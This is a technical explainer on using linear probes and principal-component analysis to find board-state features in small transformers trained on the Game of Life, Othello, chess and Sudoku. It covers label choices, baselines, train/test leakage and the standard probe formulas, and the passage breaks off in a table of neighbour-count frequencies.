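# Using linear probes and principal components to find which world-state features a small transformer represents

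## What is being looked for: board facts as directions in a network's activations

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, moves in a game, cells of a grid) and predicts other tokens in the sequence. Large language models are transformers. To learn how such networks arrive at their predictions, researchers often train small ones on artificial worlds, such as a board game or a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state step by step under a fixed local rule. Researchers can calculate every relevant fact about such a world exactly and compare it with the numbers inside the network.

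World-state features are facts about the modelled world that can be computed from the input, such as whether a given cell is alive or how many of its neighbours are. Researchers often look for them with two simple tools. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a named feature from the network's internal numbers, with the network itself left unchanged. Principal-component analysis (PCA) uses no labels and finds the directions along which those numbers vary most.

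### The Game of Life

John Conway's Game of Life runs on a two-dimensional grid whose cells are either alive (1) or dead (0). A cell's next state depends on its present state, s, and the number of live cells among its eight neighbours, n. The next state is 1 if n = 3, or if s = 1 and n = 2, and 0 otherwise.

A cell's current state s affects its next state only when it has exactly two live neighbours (n = 2). With three, the next state is always alive, and with any other number it is always dead. If each cell is alive with probability one half, 28 of the 256 equally likely neighbourhoods, or about 11 percent, contain exactly two live cells.

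There are two values of s and nine of n, so a rule of this type is a table with 18 rows. Each row can hold a 0 or a 1, which gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules. Guo and Liu (2026) use this whole family as a test bed in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* Life has a 1 in rows (0, 3), (1, 2) and (1, 3) and a 0 everywhere else. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2025) uses the usual shorthand for Life, B3/S23, which means birth on three live neighbors and survival on two or three.

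A very small network can compute the rule. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) hand-set the weights of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the grid, and needed only 25 weights to compute one step without error. A reviewer of their paper suggested an even smaller network. One filter counts the live neighbours and outputs 0 for a count of two, 1 for a count of three and −1 for anything else. The network then adds that score to s and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. It plays Life perfectly, but the score is −1 whether a cell has four live neighbours or seven. So a network can follow the rule exactly without passing the neighbour count on to its later layers.

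### From tokens to activation vectors

A transformer receives an 8×8 board as a sequence of 64 tokens, row after row, without the grid's geometry. If the tokens are numbered from 0, the cell in the fourth row and fifth column is token 28, and its neighbours are tokens 19, 20, 21, 27, 29, 35, 36 and 37.

The network first looks up each token in a table, the embedding, which supplies a list of numbers for it. In the network described below there are 512 of them. This list is the first activation vector at that position. In general, an activation vector is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer and one token position for one input. Each layer then changes it in two steps. If h is the activation vector that enters the layer, these are

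a = h + Attention(h and the vectors at other positions)

h′ = a + MLP(a)

and h′ goes on to the next layer. (The formulas omit layer normalisation, a rescaling before each step.)

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the available positions, forms a weighted sum of their linearly transformed activation vectors, and adds the result to the position's own vector. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to every entry, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the original vector. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for each possible token, which gives the prediction.

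Each step adds to the vector at a position rather than replacing it, so the vector is a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. In an eight-layer network, the final total is the embedding plus sixteen added vectors. What one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it.

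This limits where a board fact can appear. Before the first attention step, the vector at position 28 depends only on that cell's own token and its position. A probe there can find s, but it can find n only through whatever correlation the boards happen to have between a cell and its surroundings. The neighbours' states have to arrive through attention, and Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how that can happen in *Spatial Induction Heads*. They trained two-layer transformers on automata whose rule the network had to infer from earlier steps. Attention in the first layer concentrated on the scattered cells that mattered for the prediction and gathered their states into the residual stream of a single position. The second layer then matched that neighbourhood against earlier occurrences of it. Results from linear probes at each layer were consistent with this account.

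The position matters as much as the layer. Many transformers are causal, meaning that each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. There, position 28 never receives tokens 29, 35, 36 and 37, so the full neighbour count of that cell can appear only later in the sequence, for example where the network predicts the cell's next state. A probe trained for n at position 28 would then perform poorly regardless of how the network handles counts.

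Transformers can still learn Life. In *LifeGPT*, Berkovich and Buehler (2024) trained a 12-layer transformer on 32×32 boards and reached at least 99.9 percent accuracy after about 20 passes through the training data. Guo and Liu used a stricter test, which required all 512 cells to be correct across eight successive 8×8 boards. A two-layer transformer with 166,000 parameters passed every time. However, performance can depend on how the network encodes position. When they used rotary positions, which mark a token's place by rotating the vectors that attention compares, and numbered the tokens in a single sequence, a similar network passed only 39.1 percent of its runs. About 95 percent of its errors were in the 28 border cells, whose neighbours wrap around to the opposite edge of the board. Using separate rotations for row and column raised the pass rate to 100 percent. Studies of how a network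 represents the rule should therefore first check that the network has learned it.

### A fact as a direction

The natural way to look for a feature such as "alive" is as a direction in the residual stream, meaning a unit vector that may point anywhere in the space. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. The individual coordinates therefore have no special status, and there is no general reason to expect one of the 512 numbers to represent "alive" by itself.

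Suppose an activation vector had three entries instead of 512, and the candidate direction for "alive" were u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). To project the vector onto u, we multiply the matching entries and add the products, just as we would with 512 entries. If a live cell has activation vector (2, 1, −1), the projection is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.0. If the cell is dead and the rest of the board is unchanged, suppose the vector becomes (0.2, −1.4, −1). The projection is then 0.12 − 1.12 + 0 = −1.0. The first two entries changed by different amounts, but the difference between the vectors is exactly 3u, and the projection alone separates live from dead.

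Networks are usually expected to store facts as directions because each layer begins by applying a linear map to the residual stream, so the next layer can use a fact that lies along a direction in one step. This makes the arrangement plausible but doesn't guarantee it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on the architecture, argues that the additive design doesn't guarantee it either. If someone adds a vector v to the stream at one layer, the later layers respond through their non-linear functions, and nothing in the architecture ensures that the effect further on will be simple. The note concludes that the question has to be settled by experiment, and experimental results are mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many features that researchers found along directions, including the board state in a network trained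 on Othello. It also lists exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

### The Interfere project

In *Interfere*, an informal project, GitHub user plugyawn applied both linear probes and principal components to a transformer trained on variants of the Game of Life. The network has eight layers, each with eight attention heads, and activation vectors of width 512. Each layer has four 512×512 attention matrices and two 512×2048 MLP matrices, about 3.1 million weights, so the eight layers have 25 million parameters in total. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the same count for Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal Othello moves. That is small for a language model but a million times the 25 weights that suffice for the Game of Life. Plugyawn chose this size deliberately, to see what a general-purpose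 network does when a simple rule exists and nothing in the design points towards it.

Each training sequence consists of 18 rule bits, the current board and the next board, with marker tokens in between. The README, the project's description page, does not explain what each bit means, but 18 matches the number of rows in the table above, which would give one bit for the outcome of each combination of s and n. During training, plugyawn hid tokens of the next board and had the network fill them in from the rule and the current board. Training ran over roughly 0.6 billion tokens, to what the README calls "near-perfect overfitting" on Life. That phrase does not establish how well the network does on boards it was not trained on.

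plugyawn expected live and dead cells to be linearly separable, attention to concentrate on the 3×3 neighbourhood, and some layers to specialise in the rule bits. Probes and PCA were then supposed to reveal which properties of the system were most salient, that is, most prominent in the activations. Part of this came out as expected. In the first two layers about five heads in eight attended locally, and by the last layer that locality had largely gone. The top principal component in the early layers separated live cells from dead ones.

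The probes worked, but were "weaker than expected", and later layers were not consistently easier to read than earlier ones. The network did not "cleanly encode exact neighbor counts". plugyawn's explanation is that Life depends more on thresholds than on exact values. This is a reasonable guess, and the reviewer's tiny network makes it more plausible.

The README gives no accuracy figures, though, so its observations are questions to pursue, not evidence for an answer. "Weaker than expected" might mean 95 percent accuracy or 55. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature, the data, a measure of error and how much error to tolerate. The README identifies the model and the feature but omits three details, any of which could turn a strong result into a weak one: the token positions at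 which plugyawn probed for the count, the boards used, and whether near misses received any credit.

### Four claims to keep apart

The README also refers to features that are "linearly accessible", features that the network "cleanly" encodes, and properties that it "prioritizes". These phrases sound alike but cover at least four different claims.

1. A feature is readable if a linear probe can predict its value from activation vectors that played no part in the probe's training.
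2. A feature is encoded as a direction if the activation vector moves along one fixed direction whenever the feature changes and the rest of the input's features stay the same.
3. A feature is used if altering the activation vector to match a different value of the feature changes the network's output as that value would require.
4. A feature is important if the network's output depends on it more heavily than on other features.

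*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that encoding a feature in a network's activations does not guarantee that a linear probe can read it. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, "alive" adds the vector (1, 0), and "on the border of the board" adds (0.6, 0.8). A dead border cell then has activation vector (0.6, 0.8), and projecting it onto the "alive" direction gives 0.6, compared with 1 for a live interior cell. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) avoids this interference, returning 0 for the dead border cell and 1 for a live cell, on the border or off it. The direction in which a fact moves the activations, its encoding direction, therefore need not be its readout direction, the set of weights that recovers the fact best. The gap between encoding and reading widens as more features are active at once. The paper notes that if at most k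 of m features are active in any input, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to store them all so that some non-linear method can recover them. It proves that linear probes need a number of dimensions that grows roughly with the square of k. A network could therefore encode every feature as a direction and still have some that no linear probe can recover.

Lee and colleagues find that, after showing a feature can be read from a network's activations, the literature is most likely to skip showing that the network uses it. A probe tests whether the activations carry information about the feature, but that information may have no effect on the output. In Life, use can be tested by changing a dead cell's activation vector to that of a live cell. If the cell has two live neighbours, its predicted next state should flip from dead to alive. If it has five, the prediction should stay the same.

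Importance is the hardest of the four to establish, and the one people are most tempted to assert from PCA. plugyawn takes the top component as confirmation that live versus dead is "a first-class feature", while calling the result unsurprising. It is unsurprising because the activation vectors of board cells initially differ only in token and position, and the token is either a 0 or a 1. A large share of their early variation was therefore likely to follow the difference between 0 and 1, whatever the later layers did with it.

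## Choosing which features to test, and in what terms

A linear probe needs labels, so a researcher must first decide which facts to look for and how to express them. Most facts can be expressed in more than one way. For example, a disc on a game board can be labeled as black or white, or as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A network may represent only one of these along a direction, in which case the probe's score depends on the choice of labels as much as on the network. Experiments on Othello and Sudoku show how large this effect can be.

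### Othello: which colour, or whose disc

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, but it is never removed.

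In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token names the tile just played, and the input never gives the colour of any disc. The network's top prediction was an illegal move 93.29 percent of the time before training and 0.01 percent of the time after.

Li and colleagues then trained linear probes at each layer to classify every tile as black, white or empty. The lowest error rate was 20.4 percent, after the third layer. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer reached 1.7 percent after the seventh. Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 52.95 percent, since about 34 of the 64 tiles hold a disc on average. Linear probes on an untrained network had an error rate of 26.7 percent at best, so training seemed to have added little that a linear probe could detect. On a second network, trained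 on championship games, the best linear probe had an error rate of 23.6 percent and the best non-linear one 9.4 percent. They concluded that the network's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way".

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the other player. After each move, the discs already on the board switch labels, except for those the move flipped. Flipped discs keep their label because their colour and the turn both change. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent at eight successive points in the network, with Li and colleagues' error rates converted to accuracies.

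| Point | Li and colleagues: linear, black/white, untrained network | Li and colleagues: linear, black/white | Li and colleagues: non-linear, black/white | Nanda and colleagues: linear, untrained network | Nanda and colleagues: linear, black/white | Nanda and colleagues: non-linear, black/white | Nanda and colleagues: linear, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 37.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
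| 2 | 72.9 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 35.1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 33.9 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 35.5 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 71.7 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 34.8 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 6 | 71.5 | 78.4 | 98.2 | 34.7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 7 | 71.3 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 34.4 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 8 | 71.1 | 76.9 | 95.4 | 34.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The numbered points probably do not match exactly from one column to the next. Nanda and colleagues label their first point as the start of the residual stream, where an activation vector depends only on the latest move and its position. An accuracy of 62 percent is plausible there, since they got 61.8 percent by guessing each tile's most common state at that stage of the game, but 90.9 percent is not plausible. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, repeated the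 comparison and found 90.8 percent at the first layer, so the mine/yours column most likely starts one layer later than Nanda and colleagues' two black/white columns. The mismatch does not affect the conclusion, because in the replication the accuracy for black/white labels stayed between 74.9 and 75.8 percent at every layer, while the accuracy for mine/yours labels rose to 99.5 percent. The untrained baseline of about 35 percent is also odd, since always answering "empty" would do better. Li and colleagues' 73 percent is the safer comparison.

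### Why the labels made the difference

For one filled tile, let c be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let p be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's, and let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". A disc is mine when it belongs to the player whose turn it is, so m = c × p and c = m × p.

If the network represents m along one direction and p along another, a linear probe's score for "black" has the form αm + βp + γ. The score must be positive for the two combinations that mean black (m = p = 1 and m = p = −1) and negative for the two that mean white (m = 1, p = −1 and the reverse). The two "black" scores add up to 2γ, so γ must be positive, but the two "white" scores also add up to 2γ, so γ must be negative. No weights can satisfy both conditions. This function is exclusive or (XOR), the standard example of a function that no linear readout can compute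 from its two inputs.

One hidden layer is enough to compute it. The quantity |m + p| − 1 equals 1 when m and p agree and −1 when they differ, and two hidden units that output zero for any negative input can produce the absolute value. Li and colleagues' non-linear probes may well have read m and p from the network and computed the colour themselves. Their low error rate shows that the activations carry enough information to recover the colour, but not that the network stores it non-linearly.

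The XOR also explains the size of the linear probes' error. On average, about 47 percent of tiles are empty. A probe that separated empty tiles from filled ones perfectly and guessed the colour of the filled ones would be right about 47 + 53/2 = 73.5 percent of the time, close to the 75 percent that Nanda and colleagues measured. Separating empty from filled is easy, because a tile outside the centre is filled exactly when its token has appeared in the move list. A probe for this alone reached 98.9 percent accuracy after the first attention step, so nearly all of the remaining error was about colour.

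The researcher supplies the turn when making the new labels, but this does not solve the hard part of the decoding, because the turn is a single bit shared by the whole board and cannot reveal which discs have been flipped. The finding is also limited to relative colour, since absolute colour is largely not linearly decodable. Nanda and colleagues illustrate how much depends on the choice of feature with an imagined neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call that representation non-linear, but someone looking for squared distance, which gravity depends on, would call it linear.

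*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tests whether Othello-GPT keeps a second linear copy of the board. A probe trained at the end of layer 5 reached 99.4 percent. After the component of the activations along that probe's directions was set to zero, a newly trained probe reached only 33 percent, which is chance for three equally common labels. That layer apparently had no second copy that a linear probe could find.

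### Chess does not follow Othello exactly

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) applied the relative labels to chess. Its probes sorted each square into 13 classes, empty or one of the twelve kinds of piece, with one set of probes for white's moves and another for black's. The turn is constant within each set, so "white" and "mine" are equivalent labels and the XOR disappears. The best probe was 99.6 percent accurate on a 16-layer network, compared with 74.7 percent on an untrained one. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that linear probes in chess had worked only with relative labels.

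Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, got a different result. They trained 12-layer chess networks and probed the last layer for absolute colours, with both players' turns pooled. For a standard network trained on 16 million human games, accuracy was 97.0 percent. Empty squares inflate that number, but accuracy was still 91.8 percent on squares that held a piece or that the probe predicted held one. If colour could be recovered only through an XOR, the probe would have had to guess it for many of those pieces and would have been unlikely to score that high. The paper also reports accuracies of up to 100 percent for networks trained jointly with the probe. Joint training pushes the network to make the labels readable, so those scores don't show what a network learns from the game alone.

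The rules may explain the difference. If every disc in an Othello position changes colour and the turn changes too, the legal moves stay the same, so a network that predicts legal moves doesn't need to represent absolute colour. In chess, white and black pawns move in opposite directions, so the legal moves depend on absolute colour. This explanation is untested, and the two chess studies also differ in how they split games into tokens and which layers they probed. The black/white probe is still worth trying in other games, even though mine/yours succeeded in Othello.

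### Sudoku: cells, or rows, columns and boxes

The Othello relabelling changed how each tile was described but kept the tile as the unit. In Sudoku, the choice of unit itself mattered. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine 3×3 boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer with activation vectors of width 576 on the step-by-step output of a solving program. Each token places one digit in one cell. The clues come first, then an end-of-clues marker, then the solver's moves, including wrong guesses that it later undoes. The network solved 97.5 percent of unseen puzzles completely.

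Kniazev and Fijalkow took the activation vector at the end-of-clues marker and trained three families of linear probes after every layer, on 5,120 puzzles, with another 1,280 for testing:

- 81 probes, one per cell, that chose which of the nine digits the cell held;
- 729 yes-or-no probes, one per cell and digit, for whether the digit was a candidate for that cell if empty, meaning that it did not yet appear in the cell's row, column or box;
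- 243 yes-or-no probes, one for each digit and each row, column or box, for whether the digit was already there.

The cell probes levelled off at about 80 percent from layer 4 onwards. That is far above the 11 percent expected from guessing among nine digits, but surprisingly low given that the clues include the contents of every filled cell. The candidate probes scored 1.0 in layers 4 to 6 on exact match, which counts a cell as correct only if all nine digits are right. The row, column and box probes also scored 1.0 on exact match in the middle layers and, unlike the candidate probes, did not get worse at the last layer.

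Arithmetic explains the pattern if the network represents the row, column and box facts as directions in its activations. For a given cell and digit, let R, C and B be 1 if the digit is already in the cell's row, column or box, respectively, and 0 if not. The digit is a candidate exactly when R + C + B = 0, so the score 0.5 − R − C − B is positive for candidates and negative for all other digits. A linear probe can compute this score because it is linear in R, C and B.

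No function of R, C and B, linear or otherwise, determines whether a cell is filled with a given digit, however. If the top-left cell holds a 5, then R, C and B are all 1 for the digit 5. They are also all 1 if that cell is empty and there are 5s in row 1, column 5, in row 6, column 1, and in row 2, column 3.

A rough calculation suggests that this could account for most of the 80 percent plateau. Suppose a puzzle has 24 clues and a given cell holds a 7. If a probe picks the digit with the highest R + C + B, a 5 will tie with the 7 only if the clues include the 5 of that row, of that column and of that box. In the finished grid, the row's 5 lies inside the box a quarter of the time, and so does the column's, but never both. So two clues are enough for a tie in half of all cases, and three are needed in the other half. Each of the other 80 cells has a 23/80 chance, about 0.29, of being a clue,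 so the probability of a tie is about ½(0.29² + 0.29³), or 5 percent, for each of the eight wrong digits. With ties broken at random, the probe would be right about 81 percent of the time. The close match is partly luck, as 27 clues would give 76 percent. If this explanation is right, the cell probes' mistakes should mostly be digits that appear in all three of the row, column and box, which is easy to check.

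The plateau also applies only to the end-of-clues marker. The embedding at each clue's own position already identifies the cell and digit. There is no obvious reason for the network to gather every filled cell at the marker too, since the next move depends on which digits are still allowed.

The weights of the candidate probes fit the same account. Suppose each weight vector were the sum of a row, a column and a box direction, all of equal length and at right angles. The cosine similarity of two vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) would then be 1/3 for cells that share one of the three, 2/3 for cells that share two, and 0 for cells that share none. At layer 6, for probes of the same digit, Kniazev and Fijalkow measured averages of about 0.33, 0.65 and −0.02, respectively.

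### When a fixed threshold hides a good direction

Kniazev and Fijalkow also applied the row, column and box probes, without retraining, to later positions in the solution. Exact match fell steadily towards zero as the grid filled. On that measure alone, the network seems to lose its representation of the board as it solves the puzzle.

A second measure, the AUC (area under the ROC curve), showed otherwise and stayed at about 1.0 throughout for layers 4 to 7. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. It depends only on the ranking of the scores, not on where the probe draws the line between yes and no.

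Suppose a probe scores present digits 2 and absent digits −2 at the end of the clues, with the threshold at 0. If every score later drops by 3, present digits score −1 and absent digits −5, so the probe classifies every digit as absent. Present digits still score higher than absent ones, so moving the threshold to −3 would restore perfect accuracy.

Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the drop to the changing proportion of digits that are present, since the probes learned their thresholds on much emptier boards. This can only be part of the reason. If present and absent digits had kept their old scores, the old threshold would still have separated them, whatever their proportions. The activations must also have shifted along the probe directions as the puzzle progressed. The directions remain usable, but the right threshold depends on the stage of the puzzle, so accuracy at a fixed threshold can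 understate how well they separate present from absent digits.

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) avoided the threshold in another way in an earlier Sudoku study, *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*. They read candidates from the network's output instead of training a probe. If the solver had k candidates for a cell, they took the k digits that the network ranked highest and counted how many matched the solver's. This too tests only the ranking, because the solver supplies the correct number of candidates.

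### Structure shared between directions

A linear probe for Othello has three directions for each of the 64 squares, and training treats all 192 as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether they could be built from a smaller set of parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label (empty, current player or opponent). It also learns a linear map that turns the activation vector h into a matrix B. The score for a given square and label is

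score = rᵀ B f

For a given square and label, r and f are constants and B is a linear function of h, so the score is still a linear readout of h. Unlike in an ordinary probe, all squares share the same three label vectors, and all labels share the same square vectors.

The probe reached 99 percent accuracy with 52 numbers per square and two per label, which takes 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the 192 separate directions. Two numbers per label was the minimum, with one axis separating empty from filled squares and the other separating the current player's discs from the opponent's. With 64 numbers per square, the probe doesn't really compress anything and only rewrites the ordinary linear probes in another form.

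Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg compared their probe with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard way of compressing the 192 directions by rebuilding them from a limited number of shared ones. With the same number of parameters, the decomposition reached only 85 percent. The comparison somewhat favours their probe, because they trained it to classify squares, while the decomposition only approximates the original weights.

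Two control probes provided a better test. One used artificial codes in place of the network's activations. Each combination of square and label had its own random vector, and a board's code was the sum of its 64 vectors. The other probe used boards with independently random labels. Both also reached 99 percent accuracy on their own data, so high accuracy with few parameters is weak evidence that the network itself shares structure between squares.

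The arrangement of the square vectors is stronger evidence. For Othello-GPT, about 60 percent of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were its neighbours on the board, far more than in either control. Row and column distances explained 54 percent of the variation in similarity between square vectors, against 24 percent for the random codes and 3 percent for the random boards. Since the random codes reached 24 percent, some of the geometry comes from the games themselves and the form of the probe. A random-code control would also be useful for the Sudoku cosines, because candidate labels for cells in the same row are correlated whatever the network does.

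Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg do not claim that Othello-GPT computes with tensor products or stores squares and colours separately. They point out that this kind of probe requires knowing in advance what structure to look for. It therefore adds another hypothesis to test, and researchers still have to choose what to test.

### Drawing up a list of codings

Before training any probes, it helps to list several codings of each fact, starting from what the network has to predict. In Othello, asking which changes to the board leave the legal moves the same leads to coding discs as "mine" or "yours". The rules of Sudoku apply to rows, columns and boxes, which suggests codings in those terms. For the Game of Life, the list should include coarser codings of the neighbour count, such as "two, three or anything else", as well as the exact count. The most obvious human description is also worth including,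 since it sometimes works, as it does in chess.

Some codings are easy to overlook. Nanda and colleagues probed for the tiles that had changed colour on the last move, which is separate from the current state of the board. The F1 score, which combines the share of flipped tiles a probe finds with the share of its "flipped" answers that are right, reached 97.1 percent. The equivalent for Life would be whether a cell is about to change. "Candidate" also has more than one meaning in Sudoku. The solver that Shah and colleagues used sometimes ruled out digits that did not yet appear in the cell's row, column or box, so its candidate lists could be shorter than those of Kniazev and Fijalkow.

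If a coding does badly, it can help to split the data by a variable that might reverse the labels, such as whose turn it is. If a probe fails when trained on all positions but succeeds when trained on white's turns or black's turns alone, the labels are probably an XOR of whose turn it is and a feature the model represents linearly. This check takes a few minutes and needs no new labels.

Probes for all the codings should use the same layers, token positions and training data, and should be scored on both accuracy and a threshold-free measure such as AUC. Trying more codings makes it more likely that one will look good by chance, so the final score should come from boards that weren't used to choose the best coding.

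The write-up should include the failures and their scores. The 75 percent in Othello is informative because a probe that could detect discs but not their colours would score almost exactly that, and the 80 percent in Sudoku can be checked in a similar way. plugyawn's remark about neighbour counts in a Life network can't be checked this way because it came without a score. Even if every coding on the list failed, that would rule out only those codings, at the layers and positions tested.

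## Fitting a linear probe and checking it against baselines

Each coding on the list becomes a column of labels, and fitting a probe to it takes a few lines of code. Interpreting the score takes more care, because a high score may come from the network's computation, but also from imbalanced labels, test data that nearly repeat the training data, the input tokens, or the probe itself.

### Collecting the activations

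The network's weights stay frozen, so training adjusts only the probe. Researchers usually fit a separate probe to the embedding and to each layer's output, which makes nine probes for an eight-layer network. They also choose which token position to probe. In a network trained on Conway's Game of Life, the obvious candidates are the cell's own token and the position where the network predicts that cell's next state.

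The next step is to run boards through the network and store the activation vectors with their labels. 5,000 boards of 64 cells produce 320,000 vectors of 512 numbers at each layer, or about 650 megabytes per layer.

Indexing errors are easy to make. If 18 rule bits and a marker token come before the board, cell 28 is not token 28, and an index that is off by one makes the probe read a neighboring cell. A quick check is to probe the embedding for the cell's own state, s. The vector there comes straight from the token, which is s, so the probe should be right every time. If 30 percent of cells are alive and the probe scores only 70 percent, it is doing no better than always predicting "dead", and the index is probably wrong. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a related error in a language model, where the software had added the start-of-text token twice and the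 probe scored at chance. Removing the duplicate changed both the score and the choice of layer.

### Splitting by board

The researcher trains the probe on some of the boards, say 80 percent, and tests it on the rest. All the cells of a board have to be in the same set, because the 3×3 blocks around two adjacent cells share six of their nine cells, and after a few attention steps any position may carry information about the whole board. If the researcher split individual cells at random, almost every board would have cells in both sets, and the probe could score higher on the test by recognising boards it had already seen.

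This kind of leak can account for most of a result. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) tested whether a probe could pick the reply that people preferred from a pair. Each pair gave two rows of data, the difference between two activation vectors and the same difference with its sign reversed. The probe scored 84.5 percent when rows were split at random and 56.5 percent when pairs were kept together. A leak can also lower the score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, each example appeared in two nearly identical versions with opposite labels. Accuracy was 24 percent, well below chance, when the versions were split at random, and 56 percent when both stayed on the same side of the split.

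How much a probe's score drops when related examples are kept on the same side of the train/test split depends on the probe and the data. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), which used questions about scientists, keeping all questions about one person together lowered a non-linear probe's AUC from 0.904 to 0.765, but another method's only from 0.917 to 0.908. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found no loss (0.995 before grouping and 0.996 after). *RAPTOR* (2026), which introduces a penalised logistic probe, found that the split could also change how probing methods compared with one another. Since nobody can know in advance which case applies, grouping is the safe default.

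In the original Othello study, Li and colleagues split pairs of activation vectors and labels at random, so positions from one game could fall in both the training and test sets. Successive positions differ only by one new disc and a few flipped ones, so this overlap would tend to raise the probes' scores. It doesn't weaken their finding that linear probes for black and white did badly, but the 1.7 percent error of their non-linear probes may be somewhat too low.

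For Life, closely related boards should stay on the same side of the train/test split. If one training sequence ends with the board that starts the next, both sequences should be kept together. So should a board and its shifted, rotated and reflected copies, such as those *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) used to expand ten pairs of boards into a training set.

### Three probes

For a yes-or-no feature such as "alive", the standard probe is logistic regression. From an activation vector h it computes the probability

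p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the readout direction, with 512 weights, and b is the bias, a single number that shifts the threshold. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

over N examples, where y is 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one. The first part, the cross-entropy, is small when the correct answers get high probabilities. The second part is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength.

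In the three-number example from earlier, the live cell's projection onto u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) was 2.0 and the dead cell's was −1.0. A probe with w = 2u and b = −1 gives them scores of 3 and −3, and so probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Multiplying w and b by ten would give scores of 30 and −30 and a lower cross-entropy. When the classes are separable, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the weights grow. Adding the penalty gives the loss a minimum at finite weights, so training can converge. The penalty also discourages the large weights needed to fit chance patterns in the training boards.

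For a feature with several exclusive values, the softmax probe has a weight vector and a bias for each value k:

p_k = exp(w_k·h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j)

Training minimises the average of −log p for the correct value, plus the same kind of penalty. A probe for the nine possible neighbour counts has 9 × 513 = 4,617 parameters. It treats the counts as unrelated categories, so the formula doesn't account for 3 being closer to 4 than to 8.

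A softmax is suitable only when the values it covers exclude one another. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses three Othello probes, for empty squares, the player's own discs and the opponent's discs, each with 64 outputs. The paper's formula applies the softmax across the 64 squares. Taken literally, this means the 64 probabilities must sum to one, although the player usually has discs on many squares at once. A separate logistic output for each square would avoid this problem.

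Ridge regression treats the feature as a number. It predicts ŷ = w·h + b and minimises Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖². After subtracting the means from the activations and labels, the solution is

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy

where H has one row per example, y is now the column of labels and I is the identity matrix. For all three probes, the researcher tries several values of λ, usually in steps of ten, and picks the best on some boards set aside from the training portion. The test boards play no part in that choice.

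### What the scores leave out

Suppose each cell is alive with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and the board wraps around at its edges. The neighbour count n then follows a binomial distribution with eight trials. The table gives the share of cells with each count and the expected number of such cells in 1,000 boards.

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
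| Share of cells (%) | 5.8 | 19.8 | 29.6 | 25.4 | 13.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
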